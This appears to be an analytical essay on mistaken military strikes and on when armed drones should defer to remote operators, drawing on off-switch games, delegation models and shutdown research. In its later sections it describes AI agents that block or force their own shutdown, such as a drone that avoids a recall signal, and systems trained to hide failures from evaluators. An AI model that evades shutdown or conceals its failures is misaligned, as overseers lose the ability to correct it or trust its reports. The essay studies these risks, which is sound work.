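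American officials have confirmed very little in public. The military finished an initial review on 6 March, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, ordered a full investigation the next day, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said a general from outside CENTCOM would lead it. In May, Cooper told the House of Representatives that the damage was connected with an American attack. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States.

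The investigation's report is still secret. In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections in November. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, though the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing. ABC Color reported on 27 November, after the elections, that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would try to force the Pentagon to release them. The House version would give it 30 days after completion to send the report to the Armed Services Committee.

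#### What unnamed officials say about the cause

The public therefore knows about the cause only from journalists and their mostly unnamed sources. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that CENTCOM officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) gave much the same account, citing two sources briefed on the early findings.

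Later reports suggest that the United States had the correct information before the strike. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. The note went into a separate system from the main military targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says that analysts reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that entry.

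Commanders may also have had a more general warning. Three sources told CNN in a July report, relayed by Straight Arrow News, that the Pentagon's targeting systems marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review. Senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" as the military rushed to build its target lists, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If they are right, somebody knew the information was outdated and accepted the risk, which is a different failure from not knowing. A White House official told CNN that the investigation was continuing and that the United States does not target civilians.

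The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That would date the images to about 2019, but commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch, painted structures and assembly areas. The officials' images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these features, or they may have shown a school that nobody recognised. A newer or sharper image would have solved the first two problems but not necessarily the third.

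#### What AI did and did not do

Bloomberg's sources also blamed overreliance on the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff find and prepare targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used it to do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so for the school.

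Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data fed into Maven or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people. It points out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones.

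These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of them presents evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven worked roughly as designed, but some users relied on it for a check it did not perform. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity, because they extended their confidence in Maven's speed at assembling targets to its ability to spot outdated targets. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a source told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies.

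The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have made that check, but the same officials said no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Straight Arrow News cites a ProPublica report that CENTCOM had cut its ten-person team to one, though it later refilled some of the posts.

### Which fault was it?

None of the four cases comes down to a single fault, but in each of them one fault did most of the damage.

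| Strike | Age of the view used | Main fault | What was also missing | Who held a correcting fact | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Seconds | Incorrect: civilians taken for fighters | The report of children, weakened on its way to the officer | Screeners in Florida | 15 to 23 |
| Kunduz | Seconds | Incorrect: hospital taken for another building | The list of protected sites | Headquarters at Bagram; MSF | 42 |
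| Kabul | Seconds | Incorrect: aid worker taken for a bomber | The child on the video | Ahmadi's employer | 10 |
| Minab | Reportedly about seven years | Outdated: school listed as part of a base | The analyst's note from 2019 | An intelligence system separate from the target database | More than 150 |

In the three Afghan cases, the information was almost current, so a rule against firing on an old image would not have stopped those strikes. It could have stopped only the strike in Minab.

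By 2026 the Minab picture was just as false as the others, but it helps to call it outdated rather than incorrect because the two kinds of error require different checks. A reviewer who traced the Minab entry back to its source would have found an analyst who had looked at a military base and correctly identified it, so only a fresh look at the site could have exposed the error. In Kabul, the same review would have led to a guess about some containers, which could have exposed a belief that was never true.

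The table also shows that distance by itself explains little of what went wrong. At Kunduz, people at a base in the same country had the information that would have corrected the mistake. At Minab, the correct information was already in the American intelligence system but did not reach the target database. To catch these errors, somebody had to connect two databases, or read out a set of coordinates and compare it with a list, so faster satellites would not have helped in either case.

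### Would a machine at the scene have seen the error?

Suppose that an armed machine had been close to each target, with the sensors of its day and the same orders.

In Uruzgan, the drone's camera was good enough for trained screeners to suspect that there were children in the convoy, but not to be sure. Software in 2010 was very unlikely to do better, but it could easily have tracked the convoy and detected that it was driving away from the troops. A machine ordered to strike the vehicles only if they approached would therefore have held fire, but one ordered to strike the fighters in the three vehicles would have fired, because the order itself misidentified the people inside as fighters.

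Kunduz is the strongest case for using a machine. In 2015, software could easily have checked a target's coordinates against a stored list of protected sites, and it would have done so every time. But the crew had left without the list, and a machine launched in the same hurry might have lacked it too. The crew's human ability to interpret an unclear order led them to the hospital, whereas a machine that followed the coordinates literally might have aimed at the empty field or, once it came closer, at the building the commander had meant.

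By 2021, software could find people in aerial video with some success. A program that searched every frame of the Kabul video might have spotted the child whom the analysts missed two minutes before the launch, which was enough time to call it off. But if the courtyard had looked empty, a machine running that program would still have fired on Ahmadi, because its order would have identified him as a bomber and no camera could show what the containers held.

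The Minab strike came close to being an experiment on bad targeting information, because the weapon did exactly what its instructions specified. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates people have chosen, so its accuracy ensured that it hit the school. A camera on a drone overhead could have captured the painted field, and perhaps some of the 403 children who attended each morning. But the drone's designers would have had to program it to look for signs of a school at a place its orders called a military base. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

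Someone could have found this error without a machine at the scene. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could automatically compare targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might find a school that has its own website. It would not have helped with a white Corolla, and public maps go out of date too. An adversary could also label a barracks as a school.

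A machine would have been most likely to catch an error where the truth was visible or stored on board and its designers had programmed it to check. It would probably have repeated the errors about who people were, because the vehicles in Uruzgan and the car in Kabul were exactly where the orders placed them.

The four cases don't show that a machine should hold fire at any sign of civilians, because they include only strikes in which such signs turned out to be right. Investigators of failed strikes see the warnings that were missed and have no reason to count false ones. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 planned strikes have civilians nearby whom nobody has noticed, and that software detects them in 80 per cent of those cases but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the rest. It would stop 16 strikes correctly and 98 by mistake. Stopping all 114 may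 well be justified if a mistaken stop delays a strike by only a few minutes, but it may not be if troops are under fire, as staff at Bagram believed the soldiers in Kunduz were.

### Does being there help?

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made by soldiers on the ground. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, and was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

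Ramos was on the same mountain as his men, spoke to them directly and got their reports within moments, but his picture was still incorrect. He recalls that "every input I had pointed in the same direction", and that agreement may have been part of the problem. The intercepts indicated that an enemy was approaching. If the snipers and gunners knew this, they were likely to take any figure in the smoke for that enemy, and their reports were not fully independent of the intercepts or of each other. Ramos does not say whether they knew. The crew in Nevada had also heard about intercepted calls before they decided who was in the three vehicles.

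He argues instead that software for combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but that letting a machine make the decision would be a mistake. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as high altitude or the open ocean. But in close combat on the ground, a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and telling these apart takes judgment rather than computation.

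His own case fits that argument poorly, since a skilled human on the spot misjudged the situation. It better supports his narrower proposal. Software that tracked every Ranger's position could have warned that friendly troops were in the line of fire, without having to judge anyone's intentions. But the software could only give a warning if it detected a contradiction. If the information from the intercepts, the snipers and the gunners was all consistent, it would have needed another source, such as radio beacons on the soldiers.

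Ramos's account shows that soldiers can misidentify people even with a close and recent view, though one account cannot show whether they do so more or less often than remote crews. Being nearby may still help soldiers cut a mistake short. Ramos learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call while the fight was still going on. At Kunduz, MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes after the gunship opened fire, and headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand that the building was a hospital.

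## When should a machine defer to a human who knows less than it does?

When the drone's camera image does not fit its order, the software can strike anyway, call the strike off, or question the operator and wait. The designer needs a rule for choosing among these that works well over many strikes, including those where the operator's information is right. A machine defers when it waits for the human's decision and follows it. Most of the theory about deference comes from AI safety researchers, who want machines that let people switch them off, and from economists, who study when a manager should let a better-informed employee decide. Their models fit the farm track case fairly well, though neither group was writing about drones.

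### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a worry about machines with fixed goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Their game has one human, one robot and one proposed action, which is worth some amount *U* to the human. The robot moves first and has three options:

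- It can act at once without consulting the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell the human what it proposes and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Both sides receive the same payoff, so the robot gains nothing by acting against the human's interests. But the human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it.

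Suppose the drone's software gives an 80 per cent chance that the strike is worth +10 and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20 (all the payoffs and error rates here are illustrative). Striking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the drone waits, a human who knows *U* allows the good strikes and stops the bad ones, so the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting gains 4, although the software was already fairly confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human the gain from waiting,

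Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be harmful. (E means the average over the robot's probabilities.) The human's answer is free information about whether *U* is above zero, and free information cannot hurt a decision-maker who uses it properly.

A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting for the operator's answer, and loses if there is any chance that the answer is wrong. For an uncertain robot, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* if the operator answers wrongly with probability *e*. This beats striking at once only if the operator errs less than a third of the time. If the software is 95 per cent sure that the strike is good, the operator has to err less than about 10 per cent of the time for waiting to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous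 car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how steeply the chance of human approval rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human being more likely to approve better actions. The second is the loss that overruling would cause if it happened at random.

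A remote operator with incomplete or wrong information can reduce that first term. In the version of the game with human error, the human often makes mistakes when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. But an operator who has not seen the villagers approves the strike worth −20 as readily as the one worth +10. Approval then doesn't depend on the part of *U* that matters most, so the drone learns almost nothing about that part by waiting.

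Designers cannot fix this simply by making the software less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which relaxes their assumptions about human error, describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain asks the human so often that it is of little use.

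The original paper mentions unequal information only in a footnote, which warns that a robot lacking some key fact might do something the human knows to be disastrous. A drone that has not received news of a ceasefire is one example. The footnote does not cover the opposite case, in which the robot has the key fact and the human lacks it.

### What obedience costs

Some of the machines in the previous section's thought experiments would have fired because their orders were wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) calculate what a robot gives up by always following orders. In their model, a human and a robot see the same situation, and the human orders an action that is not always the best one. The robot does not know how much weight the human gives to each feature of an outcome. They compare a robot that obeys every order with one that uses all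 the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that best serves those wants.

If the second robot has the right model of the human and uses the evidence optimally, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and it does better whenever the human is not perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only if that order is the best one available. When the human is erratic, the robot has more mistakes to avoid but learns more slowly, because erratic orders are poor evidence.

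A robot that sometimes disobeys can lose its advantage over one that always obeys if its model of what the human cares about leaves something out. Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions when the human cared about ten features. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and some would have done better by always obeying. Software that scores strikes by target and bystanders but doesn't account for ceasefires lacks a relevant feature. If the operator recalls the drone because of a ceasefire, the software can only treat the order as a mistake.

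Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records what it would have done itself after seeing just one order. If it has the right features and picks whichever preferences make that order most likely, it should nearly always agree with the order. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, and the robot should then keep obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others.

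They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Erring that way is much safer when a weapon is ordered to stop than when it is ordered to fire. The drone may let the launcher escape if it wrongly obeys a recall, but it may kill a dozen villagers if it wrongly obeys an order to fire.

Repeated orders from a remote operator can also mislead a machine about what the operator wants. Milli and colleagues model a human who makes random mistakes about a situation that both sides can see, whereas an operator with an outdated map makes the same mistake every time. Software that could see a school, and assumed that the operator could see it too, would treat ten orders to strike it as strong evidence that the operator wants to hit schools.

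### When each side sees something different

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. Partial observability means that a decision-maker sees only part of the state of the world. In their game, chance first picks a state *S*. The human and the machine each make an observation that depends on *S*, and neither sees the other's. The machine then acts, switches itself off or waits. If it waits, the human allows the action or stops it. Both sides receive *u*ₐ(*S*) if the action happens and *u*ₒ(*S*) if it doesn't. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each side, with the highest average payoff.

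Their main example is a user who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that suits either the old system or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, not running the code yields 0, and running it yields:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
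|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to answer without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0, the average payoff from running it is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the user agrees. This plan's average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

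The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask first only when the code is modern. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and has the same goals. A user who knows the plan can also infer from being asked that the code is modern.

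Waiting every time is still optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the machine has observed, and the machine never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human has observed. Neither has to know the whole truth. Under this result, a drone can leave every decision to an operator who sees its full video and also hears the news from headquarters, even if both have missed the villagers behind the trees, because the drone has no relevant information that the operator lacks.

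Most real cases fall in between, and there Garber and colleagues found something odd. One might expect a machine to wait more often as its human becomes better informed. They give a counterexample with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code:

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

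If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask first, and the user should agree only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the user can see the full number, the assistant should run code A at once and ask only about code B, which the user should refuse on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the assistant asks half as often. This is because the user can now tell 1.0 from 1.1, and that knowledge is most useful if a question always means code B.

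Messages can have the same effect. If either side can send its whole observation, the other can decide alone. Garber and colleagues show that when the machine has only a few possible messages to choose from, adding one more can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. They also construct games in which a machine waits less after losing some of its own information.

When both sides follow the best plan, more information or more messages never lower the average payoff. Garber and colleagues still think it matters how often the machine waits, because a model's payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. A commander might want a person to approve every strike, whether or not this improves the average. That commander needs a rule requiring approval, and shouldn't expect a better video link alone to make the machine wait for it. The odd results are proofs that such cases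 exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise outside constructed examples.

### Four possible strikes

At the farm track, suppose the operator knows whether the commander still wants the strike, and the drone's camera shows whether civilians are near the launcher. Four cases are equally likely. Not striking yields 0, and striking yields:

| | Target alone | Civilians present |
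|---|---|---|
| Commander still wants the strike | +10 | −20 |
| Commander has called it off | −15 | −40 |

If the drone always waits and cannot report what it sees, an operator who knows that the strike is still on would get an average of (10 − 20)/2 = −5 by approving it, and so should refuse. The operator also refuses if the commander has called the strike off, so nothing is ever struck and the plan yields 0. If the drone instead strikes on its own whenever the view is clear, it hits the right target in one case and breaks the ceasefire in another, for an average of (10 − 15)/4 = −1.25.

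The best plan uses both the drone's information and the operator's. The drone cancels the strike if it detects civilians and otherwise requests approval from the operator, who gives it only if the commander still wants the strike. This plan yields 10/4 = +2.5. It gives the machine a one-way veto, so the machine may withhold a strike but may not start one without the operator's approval.

The file-deleting assistant does well by acting alone on legacy code because the worst result is that nothing happens. None of the drone's possible mistakes is that mild. Even when the drone has a clear view, striking without the operator's information has an average payoff of (10 − 15)/2 = −2.5.

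The result is the same on average whether the drone or the operator makes the final decision, as long as the one deciding receives the missing fact. The drone could report "no civilians" and let the operator decide, or the operator could report "still wanted" and let the drone decide. Either message is a single yes or no, which needs far less bandwidth than video. But an operator who receives "no civilians" instead of an image relies entirely on the software that produced the message.

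The ranking of the plans also depends on how common each case is. Suppose that the commander still wants 90 per cent of strikes, that 90 per cent of targets are alone, and that the two are unrelated:

| Plan | Average, four cases equally likely | Average, 90 per cent wanted and 90 per cent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait, without reporting the view | 0 | 6.3 |
| Strike alone on a clear view | −1.25 | 6.75 |
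| Strike only if both agree | 2.5 | 8.1 |

Requiring the drone and the operator to agree is best in both columns. But letting the drone act alone goes from worst in the first column to second best in the second, because the ceasefires it would violate are rarer. A force that seldom cancels strikes might therefore conclude from its own records that the operator adds little, even though it would need the operator to stop strikes when a war ends.

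The plan works only if the operator understands why the drone is asking. Garber and colleagues also study humans who ignore what the machine's question implies. At the farm track, such an operator would still see an even chance that civilians were present, refuse every strike and bring the average payoff back to 0. Garber and colleagues consider such humans realistic, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two about what others would do. With such a human, extra information can lower the average payoff, which could give the machine a reason to show the human less.

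An overconfident operator makes the opposite mistake and assumes that nobody is near the target. If the drone always waits, this operator approves every strike the commander still wants, and the average result is (10 − 20)/4 = −2.5. With the one-way veto, the average is +2.5, because the drone has already cancelled the strikes with civilians near the target. The veto therefore helps most when the operator is wrong about the scene and doesn't know it.

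### When the machine has different priorities

In all these games, the human and the machine have the same goal. A real drone's objectives may differ from the commander's. If its designers rewarded it for saving fuel or confirming targets quickly, its choices will favor those goals even when its information is excellent.

Economists have long studied this problem in companies. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a manager does better by letting a better-informed employee decide than by asking for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a standard version of the model, in which the best choice for the manager is a number θ. If the decision is *y*, the manager loses (*y* − θ)². The employee would prefer θ + *b*, where the constant *b*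 is the employee's bias.

A simple rule follows if neither side can talk to the other. Suppose the operator's choices are right on average but scatter around θ with variance *V*ₕ. The machine's choices scatter with variance *V*ₘ around a point that is off by *b*. The average squared loss is *V*ₕ if the operator decides and *b*² + *V*ₘ if the machine does, so the operator should delegate if

*b*² + *V*ₘ < *V*ₕ.

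Suppose the launcher has driven off and someone has to choose where along the road the drone starts looking. The operator's guess has a typical error of 3 kilometres, so *V*ₕ is 9. The drone's estimate has a typical error of half a kilometre, so *V*ₘ is 0.25, but its software starts the search 2 kilometres too close to save fuel, and this bias adds 2², or 4. The total of 4.25 is well below 9, so the drone should choose. If a new satellite image cuts the operator's typical error to 1 kilometre, *V*ₕ falls to 1 and the operator should choose. More bias in the drone is therefore acceptable when the operator's information is older.

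Bias that varies from problem to problem increases losses even when it averages to zero. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses squared losses to model people deciding whether to delegate to a generative AI system with this kind of bias. If a drone starts 3 kilometres too far north on half its searches and 3 kilometres too far south on the rest, its average bias is zero, but it still adds 3 squared, or 9, to the average loss. In that model, people with unusual preferences gain least from delegating, which is a warning for a commander whose mission is unlike the ones the software was built for.

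The answer changes if the machine can tell the operator what it knows. Alonso and Matouschek explain, following Crawford and Sobel (1982), that a biased employee in these models reveals only a range in which the truth lies, because the manager would not believe anything more precise. Delegation can beat advice because of that lost detail. A drone, unlike that employee, can be designed to report its estimate before the fuel-saving adjustment. If the link carries the report in time, the operator can use the estimate directly and get an average loss of 0.25, much lower than 4.25 or 9, so honest reporting beats delegation here.

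#### Rare disasters

The rule is a poor guide to firing a weapon. Suppose an operator's aim point is always about 10 metres off, giving an average squared error of about 100. Software places it perfectly in 999 strikes out of 1,000, but misses by 300 metres in a random direction in the other. Its average squared error is 90,000/1,000 = 90, so the rule favours the software. But a warhead that destroys everything within 15 metres would still destroy the target despite the operator's error, while an error of 300 metres could put the missile on a hospital. The gunship at Kunduz hit a building a few hundred metres from the intended one.

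Squaring penalises the large miss 900 times as much as the small one, but harm from a strike does not grow smoothly with distance. It can be zero up to some distance and then enormous. Rare errors are also easy to miss, since there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 trial strikes would not include this error. Dessein (2000), an earlier working paper, lists the manager's aversion to risk among the things that affect the benefits of delegation. The comparison of variances leaves out the main consideration for a commander who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about average accuracy.

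Dessein's 2002 paper also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This seems to contradict the farm-track table, in which each side can stop the strike. But employees who expect to be overruled may change what they propose, which wastes their knowledge. The drone in the table shares the operator's goals, so it has no reason to do that. Also, only the operator knows whether the strike is still on. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes the finding even when goals differ. In its model, a veto is better than delegation if it makes the employee drop bad proposals they would otherwise carry out and such proposals are likely enough; in the table, three of the four possible strikes are bad.

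#### Delegating some decisions but not others

Managers can usually delegate a decision within limits. Alonso and Matouschek find that when the employee's bias is small, the best arrangement is nearly always to accept the employee's recommendation up to some threshold and impose the manager's own choice beyond it. For example, an operator could let the drone choose where to search within 5 kilometres of the last sighting, but not further away.

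*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if a person and an AI system share the same values, the person should delegate every possible decision to it only if they have "total trust" in it. Total trust means that, for every quantity and every threshold *t*, if the person learns that the system expects the quantity to be at least *t*, the person also comes to expect at least *t*. A drone that recognises vehicles well but counts people badly fails this test, because its operator should accept its identifications of vehicles but not its counts of people. If the person's and the system's values may also differ, delegating every decision requires near-perfect agreement on values too.

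Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues show that this can make sense even if the system's values are noticeably off, provided the system is accurate enough on the problems it is likely to face. They add that a more capable system may face different problems from those a person would have faced. If the operator lets the drone search the neighbouring fields, it will come across vehicles that no analyst has looked at. Its accuracy on launchers that analysts have already identified is weak evidence of how well it will judge those vehicles.

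### Delays, repeated decisions and bad sensors

All the games above assume that asking the human has no downside, and Garber and colleagues point out that the main result of the original off-switch game depends on this. Suppose again that a launcher has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each five minutes, and that the drone does not fire if it has gone. When 90 per cent of strikes are still wanted and 90 per cent of targets are alone, acting alone on a clear view yields 6.75, while requiring agreement yields 8.1 if the answer is instant. Requiring agreement is still better after a five-minute wait, at 7.29, but worse after a ten-minute wait, at 6.56. If the four cases are equally likely, though, acting alone has a negative average and no delay can justify it. A slow link is therefore a reason to let the drone act alone only if somebody can show that commanders seldom cancel strikes. A lost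 link needs separate rules, because an answer may never come.

Real humans are also not fully rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that uses machine learning to estimate a human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if its estimate includes some uncertainty, and even that may not be enough. This is an argument against giving the drone software that outputs "launcher" without any measure of uncertainty.

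A drone also makes many decisions during a flight. It can circle, look from another angle or ask again. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each one the machine either acts alone or asks for oversight. The machine asks because of the rewards it has learned, rather than because of built-in uncertainty about what people want, so whether it asks at the right moments depends on what its designers rewarded. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which adapts Garber and colleagues' game, adds a penalty for any opening move that permanently removes future options. This suits weapons well, because a drone that waits can still fire later but can't undo a strike. Designers would have to weigh the penalty against the chance that the launcher leaves while the drone waits.

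A machine that makes many decisions also has more chances to affect whether anyone can stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or try to press the button itself. If the agent cares only about results and not about which of these it did, it will reliably try to prevent the press when it expects better results from staying on, and try to cause one when it expects better results from being off. A drone that plans its own route has a similar choice whenever a hill could block a recall signal. If its score depends only on launchers destroyed, flying behind the hill may raise the score. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the usual requirement that a machine should neither block nor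 force its own shutdown and should still do its job well when nobody shuts it down. A drone could do its job perfectly when nobody shuts it down and still block or force its own shutdown on one flight in a hundred.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that both sides know how accurate the machine's observations are. Suppose the drone's software detects civilians in 80 per cent of cases where they are present and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases where there are none. If the four cases are equally likely, the one-way veto yields an average of (0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20)/4 = 1.25, half of what it yields with perfect detection. If smoke reduces detection to 50 per cent, the average falls to (0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 20)/4 = −0.25, and never striking would be better. An operator who knew about the smoke would refuse to approve strikes, but one who still believed the 80 per cent figure would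 go on approving them.

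## How well can a remote operator judge the machine?

An operator usually has to rely on the drone itself to find out whether smoke is spoiling its view. The drone's software supplies the video, the label on each vehicle, the confidence figure for each label and the message that all sensors are working. If the software fails to detect people in smoke, it may also fail to detect the smoke, and the operator then sees a field that looks empty and a message that the camera is working.

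A machine's report about itself is useful only to the extent that it would change if the machine failed. Suppose a camera develops a fault on 5 flights in 100, and its self-test still reports "working" on 4 of those 5 (illustrative numbers again). The operator sees "working" on 99 flights, 4 of them with a faulty camera. The message should therefore lower the operator's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 5 per cent to about 4, which is not enough evidence for calibrated trust.

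Two theoretical papers show how a machine's reports could mislead people systematically, even though nobody designed them to. This would be worse than the accidental errors of a weak self-test.

### Machines trained to look good

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method for chatbots, people compare two of an AI system's attempts at a task and pick the better one. An algorithm infers from these choices what people value and adjusts the system to produce more of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people see only part of each attempt. The standard algorithm assumes that they saw everything, so it rewards whatever looks good to them.

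In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and a person judges the work from a log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the assistant used a command that discards error messages. A log with no message could mean that the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation. If the person isn't suspicious enough, the assistant learns to hide failures.

The same thing could happen to a drone that learns to sweep an area for bystanders. Suppose half of its sweeps succeed, and an evaluator who sees only the log thinks that a blank log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no sweep at all:

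| What the drone did | True value | What the log shows | Value the evaluator assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swept successfully | +6 | "Complete" | +6 |
| Failed and showed the error | −5 | An error | −5 |
| Failed and hid the error | −6 | Nothing | −3 |
| Never tried | 0 | Nothing | −3 |

Hiding a failure is worse than showing it, because nobody then repairs the sensor. A drone that shows its failures has an average value of (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5, and the evaluator scores it correctly. A drone that hides them has a true average of (6 − 6)/2 = 0, but the evaluator scores it at (6 − 3)/2 = 1.5. Training on these scores teaches the drone to hide failures. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe that more than five in six blank logs mean a hidden failure.

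Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If *G* is the true value of what happened and *G*ₒ is the value the evaluator assigns, the overestimation error is max(*G*ₒ − *G*, 0) and the underestimation error is max(*G* − *G*ₒ, 0). A machine commits deceptive inflation when it looks better than it would if it behaved in the truly best way, and its average overestimation error is higher. The opposite fault, overjustification, is lowering the average underestimation error in a way that also lowers the true value. In their example, an assistant produces long logs that the person doesn't want, because the person is too suspicious of short ones. Similarly, a drone might fill a slow link with twenty pictures of an empty field to prove it had looked.

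They prove that a system trained this way must show at least one of these faults if the behaviour that looks best is not the best, and the best behaviour does not look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator doesn't know how the system behaves in general. An evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would score it correctly on average without seeing anything.

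Telling the algorithm what the evaluator can and cannot see may help. In four small simulated tests, this led to the best behaviour in three where the standard method had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices contained too little information to show what the evaluator wanted.

For drones, the result matters only if designers train the software on the judgements of people with a partial view. In a simulator, designers can avoid much of the problem by showing evaluators the full record, including bystanders the drone did not detect. But Lang and colleagues also leave out systems that directly tell people the results of their own actions. Drones do this all the time, so training on partial views can also go wrong in another way.

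### Helpful machines that show less

In that account, the problem arises because training rewards the wrong thing. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human may do best by interfering with what the human sees. Interfering here means choosing an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effects.

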